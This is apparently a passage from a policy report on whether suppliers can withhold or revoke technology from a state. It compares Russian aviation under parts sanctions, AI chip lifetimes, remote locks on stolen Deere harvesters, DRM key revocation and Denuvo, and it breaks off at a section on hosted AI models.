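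Much of that first-year fall may have had nothing to do with parts. The fall was 77 jets, and Savelyev, the transport minister, had said that Russia lost 78 aircraft abroad. The two groups can't match exactly, since his total may include other types and some seizures may have come before Cirium's first count. Airlines also parked large jets because they had lost the routes for them. Stewart and colleagues found that the number of widebodies in service fell by 48 per cent in 2022, compared with 17 per cent for the whole fleet. The counts also depend on definitions. Cirium (2022) counted 332 Boeings in the Russian fleet on 2 March 2022, while FlightGlobal, also using Cirium's data, gave a figure of 293 in the same week.

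Later figures show the shortage of repairs more clearly. According to the Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year, Russian airlines have lost nearly 60*, FATA's head, Dmitry Yadrov, said airlines withdrew 58 aircraft in 2024, either after accidents or because they could not repair them. Airlines withdrew old and expensive types first. A trade-press article reposted by Sourcehere describes several dozen withdrawals, mostly of Boeing 747s, 757s and 767s.

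The most detailed count of idle airliners comes from the Russian business daily Kommersant, and most 2026 headlines about grounded Russian fleets go back to it. Kommersant's *Великий почин* (2026) reported on 29 June that 130 airliners, 19.3 per cent of the fleet at the largest airlines, were standing idle that summer, mainly because maintenance was taking too long. Kommersant used Flightradar24, which tracks aircraft by their radio signals, and other sources. Airlines and experts told the newspaper that up to 10 per cent would be normal in summer. Euronews was almost certainly repeating the June count when it wrote in October that nearly a fifth of the aircraft were idle, double the normal rate.

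Individual airlines vary widely around the average. Lenta.ru's *Российские авиакомпании приземлили почти пятую часть парка* (2026) gives most of the figures below, and The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) gives the share for S7. The row for the Aeroflot group is the total minus the other eight airlines.

| Airline | Fleet | Idle in June 2026 | Share idle |
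|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot group | 351 | 37 | 11% |
| S7 | 104 | about 33 | 32% |
| Ural | about 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Utair | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Nordwind | 27 | 12 | 44% |
| Azur Air | 23 | 17 | 74% |

The parts shortage has fallen mainly on airlines outside the state-controlled Aeroflot group. The group is operating almost normally, while the other eight airlines together have 29 per cent of their aircraft grounded. Aeroflot may have had more money and more spare aircraft, or officials may have steered scarce parts towards it.

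S7 and Ural have the most trouble with their newest jets, from the A320neo family. All eight of Ural's A321neos are idle. S7's problem is engines, many of them made by the American company Pratt & Whitney. Sanctions are only part of the cause, because airlines outside Russia have also grounded many jets with these engines since 2023 over a manufacturing defect. But S7 can't send its engines to the authorised workshops where those airlines queue for repairs.

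The cut-off has limited Russian air travel without coming close to stopping it, and passenger numbers have held up better than the fleet. Russian airlines carried more than 120 million people in 2019, according to DW. Traffic in 2022 was 25 per cent below that level, according to figures that Vedomosti obtained after FATA had classified them. By 2025 it had recovered to about 108.5 million passengers, although it declined during that year. Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026), citing the newspaper Izvestia, attributes the decline to the shrinking fleet. The transport minister, Andrey Nikitin, expects about the same number of passengers in 2026 because the fleet is not growing.

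### Are breakdowns really four times as common?

Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, produced the best-known safety figures. It found over 120 incidents involving Russian airlines' passenger aircraft in the first eight months of 2023, compared with an average of 55 in the same months of 2018 to 2022. Russia publishes no full register of minor incidents, so the paper compiled its count from news stories, items on an aviation website and reports by the Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents. Fliegerfaust reports the paper's later counts as 161 incidents for January to November 2023 and 208 for the same months of 2024.

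The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) counts more than 800 malfunctions from January to late November 2025, up from just over 200 a year earlier. Each led to a cancelled flight or an emergency landing. Assuming an average of 150 people per flight, that is roughly one flight in 800.

There are good reasons to doubt that breakdowns quadrupled. Incidents had risen by 29 per cent the year before, and neither the fleet nor the number of passengers changed enough in 2025 to explain a fourfold rise. The 2025 count draws on Aviaincident, a channel that monitors aviation incidents. The baseline of "just over 200" looks very much like the 208 that the paper published in December 2024. If that earlier figure came from press reports, as the 2023 count did, much of the jump could come from switching to a specialist channel, which may well list incidents that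 rarely make the news, such as a cancelled flight in Siberia. Even if both figures come from Aviaincident, the channel may have gained informants over the year.

Better reporting probably doesn't explain everything. Foreign-made aircraft accounted for about 60 per cent of the incidents in 2023, up from no more than 40 per cent in any earlier year. If journalists had only become more thorough, they should have found more incidents on Russian-made aircraft too, and the shares would have stayed about the same. Journalists may have looked harder at Boeings once sanctions were in the news, which weakens this argument somewhat. But Kommersant's tracking data, which don't depend on anyone reporting an incident, also point to a maintenance problem.

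Accident figures are weak evidence of how the parts ban has affected safety. FATA says that civil aviation accidents fell by nearly 39 per cent in 2025, but the agency is reporting on its own performance, and serious accidents are so rare that the total varies a lot from year to year. The worst crash of 2025 killed 48 people on an An-24 built in 1976, a Soviet aircraft that a ban on Boeing and Airbus parts did not affect. Investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause. Andrei Menshenin, an aviation journalist quoted in Russian Life, considers the risk to passengers growing but "not yet very significant". If the trend continues, he expects Russian flight safety to be at Angola's level in ten years.

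Malfunctions have probably become more common since 2022, perhaps at least twice as common, but the data can't support a fourfold rise in a single year.

### Why the forecasts of collapse failed

In *February 2022 Letter*, Aboulafia (2022) predicted that stocks of parts, followed by cannibalisation, would keep Russia's Western jets flying for "a few weeks or months", after which the fleet would "simply grind to a halt". Others predicted it would last two weeks. By November, Aboulafia was explaining to DW that the fleet was still flying because some parts got past sanctions, airlines had stocks, they improvised, and reduced schedules let them strip idle jets. He then expected a sudden decline after six to twelve months, but that did not happen either.

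Both forecasts were right about what an airliner needs but underestimated how much Russia could adapt. An airline can make its stock of parts last longer by flying less, and a regulator can stop requiring certain parts. Smuggling also gets easier as dealers learn which routes work.

Forecasts of slow decline have been more accurate. Stewart and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the fleet would be 25 per cent smaller in 2033 than in January 2022. In October 2025 Yadrov gave a worst case in which Russia loses 339 aircraft over five years, about 30 per cent of the civil fleet. Only 109 of these are foreign-made. The rest are Russian or Soviet aircraft, many of them near the end of their service lives regardless of whether Boeing supplies parts. The outlook is worse for long-haul jets. United24 Media's *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia's Long-Haul Passenger Planes* reports that the number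 still flying is already close to the 52 that the transport ministry had forecast for 2030, although the outlet belongs to a Ukrainian government campaign and has a motive to publish bad news about Russia.

A supplier that withholds support should therefore expect the tactic to take years to work and to first hurt the users the state cares least about. That was too slow for a government hoping to end a war by grounding an enemy's airlines.

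### How quickly AI chips wear out

A data centre depends on its chip supplier less than an airline depends on Boeing, mostly because a broken chip doesn't kill anyone. No regulator makes the operator retire a chip after a set number of hours. The operator can run each chip until it fails, then move the work to another server.

The best public figures on how often chips fail come from Meta, which spent 54 days in 2024 training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. According to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer engineering, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty chips caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 per 100 chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same rate.

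But a chip that causes an interruption may still work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Operators could clear many of the faults by resetting the chip or rebooting the server, and the average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time. If many of Meta's faults could also be cleared this way, the permanent loss was well below 9 per cent a year.

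Estimates of chip lifetimes from older machines conflict. Titan, an American supercomputer, ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan in which chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and so assumes that 30 per cent of computing hardware is lost each year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, draws a very different conclusion from the same study, in which over 95 per cent of the chips in Titan's best-cooled section survived three years. Six-year survival in that section ranged from over 90 per cent in the coolest positions to a little over 60 per cent in the warmest, which means annual losses of between 2 and 8 per cent.

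One possible explanation is that 2.8 years is the average age of only the chips that failed. *GATE* notes that the replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted longer, so a bad early batch may have lowered the average. Thirty per cent a year looks too pessimistic for a well-run data centre. But newer chips draw far more power than Titan's, and nobody has yet run a large number of them for ten years.

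These rates give a half-life for the 100,000 chips that the state in the earlier example kept. If a fraction *r* of the remaining chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Setting that share to 0.5 gives a half-life of ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *r*) years.

| Annual loss | Chips left after 5 years | Chips left after 10 years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
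| 5% | 77,400 | 59,900 | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 62,400 | 38,900 | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 16,800 | 2,800 | 1.9 years |

Even if the number of chips fell by 30 per cent a year, it would take almost 13 years to reach 1,000, which would still be enough for an intelligence service.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the failure rate of real hardware changes with age. New machines fail more often during a break-in period, as Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* points out, and very old ones may start failing together. Manufacturers rarely publish the data needed to check this. Failures are also concentrated in a few machines. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) could not predict when a given chip would fail, but they could rank servers by risk, and the riskiest 5 per cent accounted for 64 per cent of later failures. A state could use such a ranking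 to keep important work off its weakest machines and strip them for parts first. It could also run its chips cooler and less intensively, much as Russian airlines flew their jets less.

### Drivers, firmware and replacements

A chip depends on its maker for two kinds of software. The driver lets the server's operating system use the chip, and the firmware is stored on the chip's circuit board. Big operators update both often. During the Llama run, Meta updated drivers and other system software about once a day, a few servers at a time, according to Epoch AI.

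The chips still work without these updates, because the old driver keeps running with the old operating system, unless the designer has made the chip depend on a licence that must be renewed. The owner does stop receiving corrections, though. Cui and colleagues found that the least reliable hardware component in the Nvidia chips they studied was a small built-in processor that takes over some of the driver's work. More than 99 per cent of its errors left the chip unusable until somebody rebooted the server, and in one case the server was out of action for 23 hours. If better firmware would help, only Nvidia could write it, so a state without updates would have to keep rebooting its servers.

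Security holes would also stay open, though this matters less for machines that are not connected to the internet. Running a new model would be a more awkward problem, because its software may require a newer driver. Engineers can often adapt the model to the old system, and a state with 100,000 chips can afford to hire them, but the work takes time and may make the model slower.

The state cannot make replacement chips, but it can buy spares in advance. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system needs 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to keep a demanding job running through failures, so some buyers will have a reserve anyway. The state can also take working chips out of broken servers and buy more through third countries. Chips are easier to smuggle than aircraft engines because they are small and valuable, and no foreign regulator asks for a chip's maintenance history.

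Much of what breaks in a data centre is equipment other than chips. None of the Illinois system's eight system-wide outages during the study came from a chip error. Networks, file systems and maintenance caused most of them, and a tornado caused one. Many companies sell cables, disks, fans and power supplies, so a chip supplier gains little from withholding those.

A cut-off in chips would therefore probably take effect even more slowly than the one in aircraft parts, but it would still limit growth. A state that can't buy more chips can't serve more users or train larger models, just as Russia can't carry more passengers than its remaining jets allow.

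### A kept model falls behind but does not get worse

Since weights don't wear out, a supplier that stops sending updates can only leave the model as it is while other people's models improve.

AI models improve quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

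Suppose the kept model does a task for a dollar on the day of the dispute. At that rate, a competitor with access to new models pays about 8 cents for the same task after one year and 0.6 cents after two. The state still pays about a dollar, mostly for electricity and for chips it already owns. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would put the competitor's cost after two years at between 1 and 4 cents. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline for a given level of performance slows over time, from 75-fold a year at first to less than 5-fold a year two years later, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The state falls far behind on cost under any of these estimates.

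A model that gets no updates also falls behind in ability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month, and o3 scored 147 the following April. At that rate, a model without updates would trail the newest ones by about 28 points after two years, nearly three times the gap between o1-mini and o3.

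The state can narrow that gap with a newer open-weight model, even on modest hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a free model will match the one the state kept within about a year of the dispute, and the state will have little need for the original supplier's updates. Russian airlines had no comparable source of new aircraft.

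All of these are losses of relative advantage. The kept model can still do the same tasks at the same speed and cost for as long as the state has chips to run it, whereas a jet eventually can't fly without an engine overhaul.

Whether relative decline helps the supplier depends on what it is worried about. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders with newer models find and fix those flaws first, even though its own skill hasn't changed. Withholding updates can therefore help until open models close the gap. It helps less when the user doesn't have to outperform an opponent. A security service that uses a model to transcribe phone calls and pick out critics of the government needs it only to be good enough, and one that was good enough in the year of the dispute will still be good enough ten years later.

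## Remote locks on tractors and copy protection on media

Withholding parts and updates takes years to have much effect, so a supplier in a hurry would rather switch the item off with a lock built in before delivery. Makers of farm machinery and machine tools use such locks to deter theft and control repairs, and publishers of films and games have used them for decades to prevent copying. In each case, the person the lock is meant to stop has the item and can work on it in private.

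### The harvesters that would not start

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over several weeks, soldiers emptied the local branch of Agrotek, a John Deere farm machinery dealer, starting with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, said that some of the machines went to a nearby village and others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where GPS last showed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt, near Grozny. CNN's source said that the people who took the harvesters there "could not even turn them on", because somebody had locked them remotely.

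The account rests largely on that source, a local businessman whom CNN did not name for his safety, and most later articles repeat it. One other piece of evidence is a comment on the dealer's Facebook page. According to DW, Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was also stolen, responded to Agrotek's posts about the thefts by saying the machines had been remotely locked. A manufacturer's comment is stronger evidence than another retelling, although Väderstad may have meant only its own products.

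It is also unclear how many machines the lock stopped. CNN's source spoke of the harvesters, and a seeder towed behind a tractor has no engine to block. Reichenberger writes in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* that "some of the equipment" was disabled, which is probably as much as the evidence supports.

The dealer, Agrotek, probably sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, and The Washington Times (2022) both credit the dealership. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) first credits "unidentified Ukrainians" and later the dealership. Cory Doctorow, a technology writer and critic of such locks, says in Doctorow (2022) that the dealership sent the code, but elsewhere refers to the tool "that Deere used". The Drive noted that the reports it had seen didn't identify the sender, and Deere didn't reply when The Drive asked. Agrotek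 had a motive and was well placed to act, because the machines were its own stock. Under Deere's system, the dealer controls a machine's data terminal until it transfers the terminal to a customer's account.

By the time CNN published its story on 1 May 2022, the new holders seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, according to the source. The source said the holders could still sell the harvesters for parts if the consultants failed. There appear to be no later public reports about the machines. The evidence therefore suggests that the lock held for a few weeks against people who had only begun to work on it, but it did not bring any of the machines back to Agrotek.

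### How a tractor receives a command to stop

A modern tractor or combine contains several small computers, called controllers, which exchange messages over an internal network. The engine controller sets the timing and amount of fuel injection, so a change to its software or settings can keep the engine from starting. Another unit on the same network uses a mobile-phone modem and a satellite-positioning receiver to report the machine's location and condition to the maker's servers.

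An owner or dealer who sees on a map that a tractor has left its yard can lock it remotely by sending a command through the maker's server. The mobile network carries the command to the tractor's modem, which passes it to the engine controller. The controller then stores an instruction not to start the engine. If it keeps that instruction in permanent memory, disconnecting the battery won't clear it.

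Deere has not said publicly which of its functions was used in Melitopol. A 2016 operator's manual, John Deere's *JDLink™ Modular Telematics Gateway 4G LTE, Service ADVISOR™ Remote, and Ethernet Switch*, describes a unit of this general kind. Owners can ask for an alert when a machine leaves a defined area or starts outside permitted hours. Dealers can read fault codes remotely and load new software onto the machine's controllers. But the manual's table of functions lists no remote stop, and according to the manual the operator has to accept any software the dealer sends, which a thief would be unlikely to do. The unit's own software, though, updates without the operator's consent. The Melitopol machines may have had a newer function, or the dealer may have used one that Deere doesn't describe to customers.

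The manual also shows how much a remote lock depends on contact with the server. After someone switches the machine off, the unit sleeps for up to seven days and calls the server at set times. It then goes into hibernation and cannot send or receive anything until someone turns the key. A harvester that had been switched off in the yard for two weeks could not receive a command until somebody started it, perhaps to drive it onto a lorry. Where there is no mobile coverage, an optional satellite link can carry short messages, but not new software for the controllers.

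A supplier that locks a machine by remote command must therefore be able to reach it at least once after the dispute begins. An airline or a farmer might not think to block that contact, but a government that had read about Melitopol would. A chip that had to keep renewing its licence would stop working once the licence expired, even if the supplier could not reach it.

### Farmers, hackers and the dealer's software

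A lock of this kind also depends on few people having the tools to clear it. Deere's machines use VIN-locking, named after the vehicle identification number, which lets only technicians with the right codes work on the internal network. A new electronic part doesn't work until someone with the dealer's software pairs it with the machine. Deere introduced these restrictions to control repairs, and American farmers have been trying to get round them for years. Some bought cracked copies of Deere's software that came from Ukraine. Unofficial versions of the dealers' tools were therefore already circulating when the harvesters reached Chechnya, though nobody has shown that these tools could clear an anti-theft lock.

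*A new jailbreak for John Deere tractors rides the right-to-repair wave* describes how a security researcher demonstrated a way past the digital locks on Deere tractors in August 2022. A month earlier, another group of researchers had spent ten days examining Deere's corporate networks and websites. They found 100 flaws, according to Fortune (2022), including some that would have let an attacker take over customers' accounts. Deere has since fixed them. The flaws were in the company's own systems, not its tractors, but anyone who takes over an account that can operate a remote lock can operate the lock.

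That gives a state buying the machines a second reason to dislike the remote lock, because it has to trust both the supplier's intentions and the security of the supplier's systems. Doctorow thinks that even moderately skilled hackers could misuse Deere's tool. John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, is less worried. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* reports his view that attackers would have to go through one of the large manufacturers and then proceed farm by farm, which would be an inefficient way to bring down a country's agriculture. He thinks that being able to disable stolen machines is a benefit overall.

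American law has been loosening dealers' exclusive control of repair tools. In 2015 the US Copyright Office allowed owners to bypass the software locks on their own vehicles, including farm machinery, for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification. Farmers sued Deere in 2022 over its hold on repairs. On 18 May 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a class settlement that includes a $99 million fund, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*. Deere also promised to supply farmers with digital repair tools for ten years. Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Deere's statement that the case ended "with no finding of wrongdoing". In 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, the campaigner Willie Cade calculates that the fund comes to about $395 per farmer after legal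 fees, and calls the deal a "bad settlement".

A second settlement, of 8 July 2026, has more to do with locks. It ended a lawsuit against Deere by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, and five states. According to *Attorney General Ellison scores wins for farmers’ right to repair in settlement* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), Deere must now enable farmers and independent repairers to clear fault codes, pair newly installed electronic parts with a machine, and restart a machine that its emissions system has shut down. Deere must also share future repair tools once more than half of its dealer locations have them. The order runs for ten years, and the FTC says it may last longer if Deere breaks the terms.

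The terms the attorney general lists don't mention anti-theft locks, so Deere may be able to keep those locks separate. That will take some care, because the same software that lets an honest farmer install a new controller could help someone else replace a locked one. An AI chip maker would face a similar conflict if it wanted customers to do their own repairs but not tamper with the lock.

Deere could also reach the machines that Russian farmers had bought, a much larger group than the 27 from Melitopol. Precision Farming Dealer's *Rethinking Cloud Connected Machines in Times of International Conflict* raised the possibility that Deere could immobilise its newest tractors in Russia with an update, "at least until hackers figured out a workaround". It also raised the question of whether the US government could order a company to do so, since that might count as taking private property without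 compensation. The measures Deere announced were commercial and do not stop a tractor already on a Russian farm. The company suspended shipments, let its Russian dealers' contracts lapse in November 2022 and sold its Russian finance business the following year.

Locking stolen harvesters is legally and commercially simpler than disabling hardware that a state has bought. The dealer still owned the harvesters, and no paying customer lost anything. A chip supplier would be acting against the hardware's owner, and its other customers would notice.

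### Machine tools that lock when somebody moves them

Computer-controlled lathes and milling machines cut metal precisely enough to make aircraft and missile parts, so exporting countries restrict where they may go. Some makers fit a device that detects when the machine has been moved and blocks the controls until the maker has checked the new location and released them. Since the trigger is inside the machine, the owner can't avoid the lock by staying offline.

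DMG MORI, a German-Japanese manufacturer, said after the invasion that it was fitting more devices "to prevent unauthorized use through unauthorized relocation". It also said it was no longer active in Russia and had stopped all production at its factory in Ulyanovsk.

Its machines are nonetheless in Russian arms factories, according to a Ukrainian military intelligence database summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Grothe's *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia* (2024), for the German broadcaster MDR, reported that the machines were apparently still being traded more than two years into the war. Leave Russia, a project that tracks foreign companies' withdrawals, says that former DMG MORI employees supply machine tools to Russian defence firms. *German machines that produce weapons for the Russian Federation*, by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency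 (NACP), reports that almost $15 million of machines and components from another German maker, Spinner, also entered Russia between February 2022 and mid-2023.

These sources don't show that the locks failed, because they don't establish which of the DMG MORI machines had a relocation device or when the machines arrived. Many could have been in Russia legally before 2022, including some built in Ulyanovsk. Nobody publishes how many sales fell through because a buyer feared the machine wouldn't run. The case does show a gap in the design. A relocation lock protects against resale and smuggling, but not against an owner who leaves the machine where the maker installed it and starts making something else. The state in the earlier example would never trigger such a lock, because it keeps its 100,000 chips in its own data centres.

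### Why copy protection is hard

Publishers of films, music and games face the problem on a much larger scale, and with less hope of recovering the item. Their locks are called digital rights management, or DRM. A film company encrypts the film on a disc so that only someone with the right key can read it. But the customer has paid to watch the film, so somebody must also sell the customer a player that contains the means of getting that key.

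Encryption works best when the sender trusts the intended reader and the attacker has only the scrambled text. With digital rights management (DRM), the intended reader is also the suspected copier. The customer has both the locked film and a device that can unlock it, and can study them for as long as necessary. The publisher relies on making the player hard to take apart or understand, an engineering obstacle much weaker than the mathematics of the encryption.

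A single failure can also be enough to defeat copy protection. Once one customer has an unlocked copy, it plays on any machine, and the locks on the other ten million copies no longer protect much. A supplier that delivers encrypted model weights to run on the recipient's own hardware faces the same risk.

### Revoking the keys of a single player

Publishers can't prevent every leak, so the designers of disc systems looked for a way to limit the damage afterwards. If somebody extracts the keys from one player and publishes them, the publisher wants those keys not to open future discs, while all other players keep working. This is difficult because many players never go online. Lotspiech, a cryptographer at IBM, calls such devices stateless in a note for the Internet Research Task Force. A stateless player can't receive new keys or store old warnings, so it has only its factory keys and whatever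 is on the disc being played.

The solution is to put the revocation on the disc. The publisher encrypts the film with a fresh key, called the session key, and then encrypts the session key several times, each time for a different group of players. These small encrypted copies of the key go in a block at the start of the disc. A player finds a copy it can open, recovers the session key and decrypts the film. To revoke a player, the publisher leaves out every copy that player could open. In *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, Naor, Naor and Lotspiech worked out two efficient ways to choose the groups.

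In the simpler method, the licensing body arranges players as the leaves of a tree. Eight players, numbered 1 to 8, form four pairs, which form two groups of four, which form one group of eight. Counting each player as a group of one, the tree has 15 groups, or subtrees. Each subtree gets its own random key, and each player ships with the keys of the four subtrees it belongs to. Player 3, for example, has the keys for itself, the pair 3–4, the group 1–4 and the group of all eight.

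While no keys have leaked, the disc needs only one ciphertext, made with the key that all eight players share. If someone leaks player 3's four keys, the disc's publisher can't use any of them again, so it looks for the largest subtrees that don't include player 3. Three subtrees are enough to cover the other seven players.

| Ciphertext of the session key | Made with the key for | Players that can open it |
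|---|---|---|
| First | Group 5–8 | 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Second | Pair 1–2 | 1 and 2 |
| Third | Player 4 alone | 4 |

Player 3 has none of these keys and can't open the disc. The other players need no update and their owners notice nothing.

With *N* players and *r* of them revoked, this method needs at most *r* log₂(*N*/*r*) ciphertexts. For eight players and one revocation, that is log₂ 8, or 3. The count grows slowly with the number of players, but it also grows with each revocation, and the block on the disc has limited room.

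Naor and colleagues' second method, called subset difference, removes most of that growth. Each of its groups contains everyone in one subtree except those in a smaller subtree within it. The publisher can revoke player 3 with a single ciphertext addressed to the other seven players. Revoking *r* players requires at most 2*r* − 1 ciphertexts, however many players exist. In the small tree, revoking players 1 and 3 requires the maximum of three ciphertexts, one for player 2, one for player 4 and one for players 5 to 8.

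The saving is large in a system of realistic size. The figures below are for 2³⁰ players, a little over a billion. The last column uses the average of about 1.25*r* that Naor and colleagues found in simulations with randomly chosen players.

| Players revoked | Subtree method, at most | Subset difference, at most | Subset difference, typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 20,000 | 1,999 | about 1,250 |
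| 100,000 | about 1.34 million | 199,999 | about 125,000 |

The drawback of subset difference is that each player must store more. A player belongs to too many groups to store a separate key for each, so it stores a short list of secret values and computes the key it needs from one of them. For a billion players, the list has 466 entries, compared with 31 keys under the subtree method. A modern device can easily store that many.

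Naor and colleagues compared their method, subset difference, with the one then used for DVD Audio, a music format whose discs set aside 3 megabytes for the block. In that space, the existing method could revoke about 10,000 devices, and subset difference up to 250,000. Subset difference was later used in AACS, the protection standard for high-definition video discs such as Blu-ray. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*, call it the most popular scheme of its kind because of that use.

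Revoking many devices together also takes few ciphertexts if they are next to each other in the tree. If one manufacturer's players fill a whole subtree, a single ciphertext for "everyone except that subtree" shuts them all out. The same would work for one country's devices if the supplier had grouped them in a subtree when it handed out the keys.

### What revocation leaves untouched

Player 3 can still play discs made before the leak, because it keeps its keys and those discs still contain a ciphertext that the keys can open. The factory presses the block into each disc, and nobody can change it afterwards. Revocation only shuts the player out of films that the publisher releases later, so its owner can go on watching an existing collection indefinitely.

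An AI model that a state already holds in usable form is like a disc already sold. Revoking keys could stop the state from opening the next version, but not from using the version already on its own drives.

The publisher also needs to know whose keys have leaked. Naor and colleagues describe a procedure for this called tracing, in which the publisher obtains a pirate decoder, feeds it specially prepared messages, and works out from its responses which keys it contains. Pirates who sell decoders can't easily keep them away from the publisher, but if a government extracts the keys from one device and uses them only in its own laboratory, the supplier has no decoder to test.

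The recipient can also benefit from waiting. Naor and colleagues note that a revoked user can record encrypted broadcasts, obtain a valid key later and then open everything it has stored. They suggest treating all keys that haven't yet been issued as revoked, so that a newly issued key can't open old broadcasts. That doesn't help if the recipient extracts a key from an older device that was still valid when the publisher sent the broadcast.

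Their security proof covers users who pool everything they know, but only if all of them have been revoked. It doesn't establish how long the next player will resist attack. AACS soon had that problem. The first discs went on sale in 2006, and hackers had published working keys by early 2007. The licensing body revoked those keys that spring. The revocation worked as designed, but within a few weeks, by the end of May, hackers had found a key that opened the new discs, and it was public too.

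### How long a lock needs to last

A lock that eventually fails may still have been useful, depending on what its owner wanted from it. The clearest evidence comes from computer games, many of which use a copy-protection product called Denuvo. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Hackers cracked some games much sooner than others, which let him estimate how much revenue a publisher loses when the protection fails early.

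A game whose Denuvo protection is cracked in the week of release earns about 20 per cent less in total than if the protection had held, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss is about 5 per cent if the protection fails after six weeks, and close to zero after twelve, because most of the people willing to pay full price have bought the game by then. Tom's Hardware quotes Volckmann's conclusion that there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", by which he means more than three months. Several large publishers already remove it some months after release.

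These figures are estimates of revenue and don't show what share of games were still protected after a year. They are also indirect, because most publishers keep sales figures private. Volckmann estimated how sales changed by combining the number of new user reviews with the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

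Volckmann also looked for features that would predict a quick failure and found none. TechSpot lists popularity, price, genre and style of play among those that made no difference. As long as hacking groups were interested in a game, the timing looked random. That should worry a government that sends one model to one state, because it can't average its losses over many releases as a games publisher can.

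### A thief, a hobbyist and a state

A lock has to hold for longer than someone will keep trying to break it, and people differ greatly in how long they can keep trying. A thief wants to sell quickly. A harvester that won't start has lost most of its value to him, and every week spent looking for a specialist adds expense and risk. The soldiers in Melitopol had military lorries, but they behaved like ordinary thieves, and the machines they took would not have justified much research into breaking the locks. A $500,000 fee for the consultants would have been a tenth of the value of all 27 machines.

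Hobbyists and independent researchers have little money but plenty of time, and many of them enjoy the challenge. They also tend to publish their methods, which spreads them to everyone who owns the same device but lets the supplier see what went wrong. Deere could fix the 100 flaws in its networks because the people who found them did not want to exploit them. The AACS licensing body could revoke the leaked keys because the hackers had posted them in public.

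A state can be as patient as a hobbyist and has far more to gain. If its 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each, they are worth $3 billion, and a tenth of that would pay for a $300 million laboratory to break the lock. Its engineers could destroy hundreds of chips while learning how the lock works, and a method that succeeded on one would probably work on the rest. They would have no reason to fear prosecution, because their government could permit the work as easily as Russia rewrote its registration rules within weeks to keep the aircraft flying.

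A state that broke a commercial lock would keep quiet about it, so there is no useful public record of how long such locks last against states. The times recorded for games and film discs mostly come from people working in their spare time. They show that locks can be broken, but they are a poor guide to how long a state would take. A lock inside an advanced chip may be much harder to break than one in a computer game, but the supplier would have to decide how much to trust it without ever having seen a state try to break it.

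Even a temporary lock could be worth having. A model locked for two years would lag well behind its competitors when the lock failed, much as a game has made most of its money after twelve weeks. Chips lose value more slowly, and at the failure rates seen in well-run data centres, more than four-fifths would still work after two years.

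## Cutting off a model that runs on the supplier's computers

A supplier that hosts its own model can revoke access by no longer answering the user's requests. The user never has the weights, so the supplier doesn't need a lock that can survive years of attack in a foreign laboratory.

### How a supplier refuses a request

Each customer has an account, and any program that uses the model sends a secret string of characters, called an API key, with every request. The supplier's server looks up the key before passing the request to the model. If the account is closed or doesn't have permission to use that model, the server returns an error instead. An engineer can cut off one customer by cancelling a key, or everybody by removing the model from the list of available models.

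Cutting off a country is harder, because a key identifies an account but not the person typing. A request's internet address usually reveals the user's country, but the user can hide it with a virtual private network, which sends traffic through a computer elsewhere. Billing addresses and phone numbers give further clues, but a company can supply acceptable ones through a subsidiary abroad. Nationality is the hardest to check. A French citizen living in Boston has a Boston internet address and probably an American bank card, so the supplier would have to ask for a passport.

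### The order of 12 June 2026

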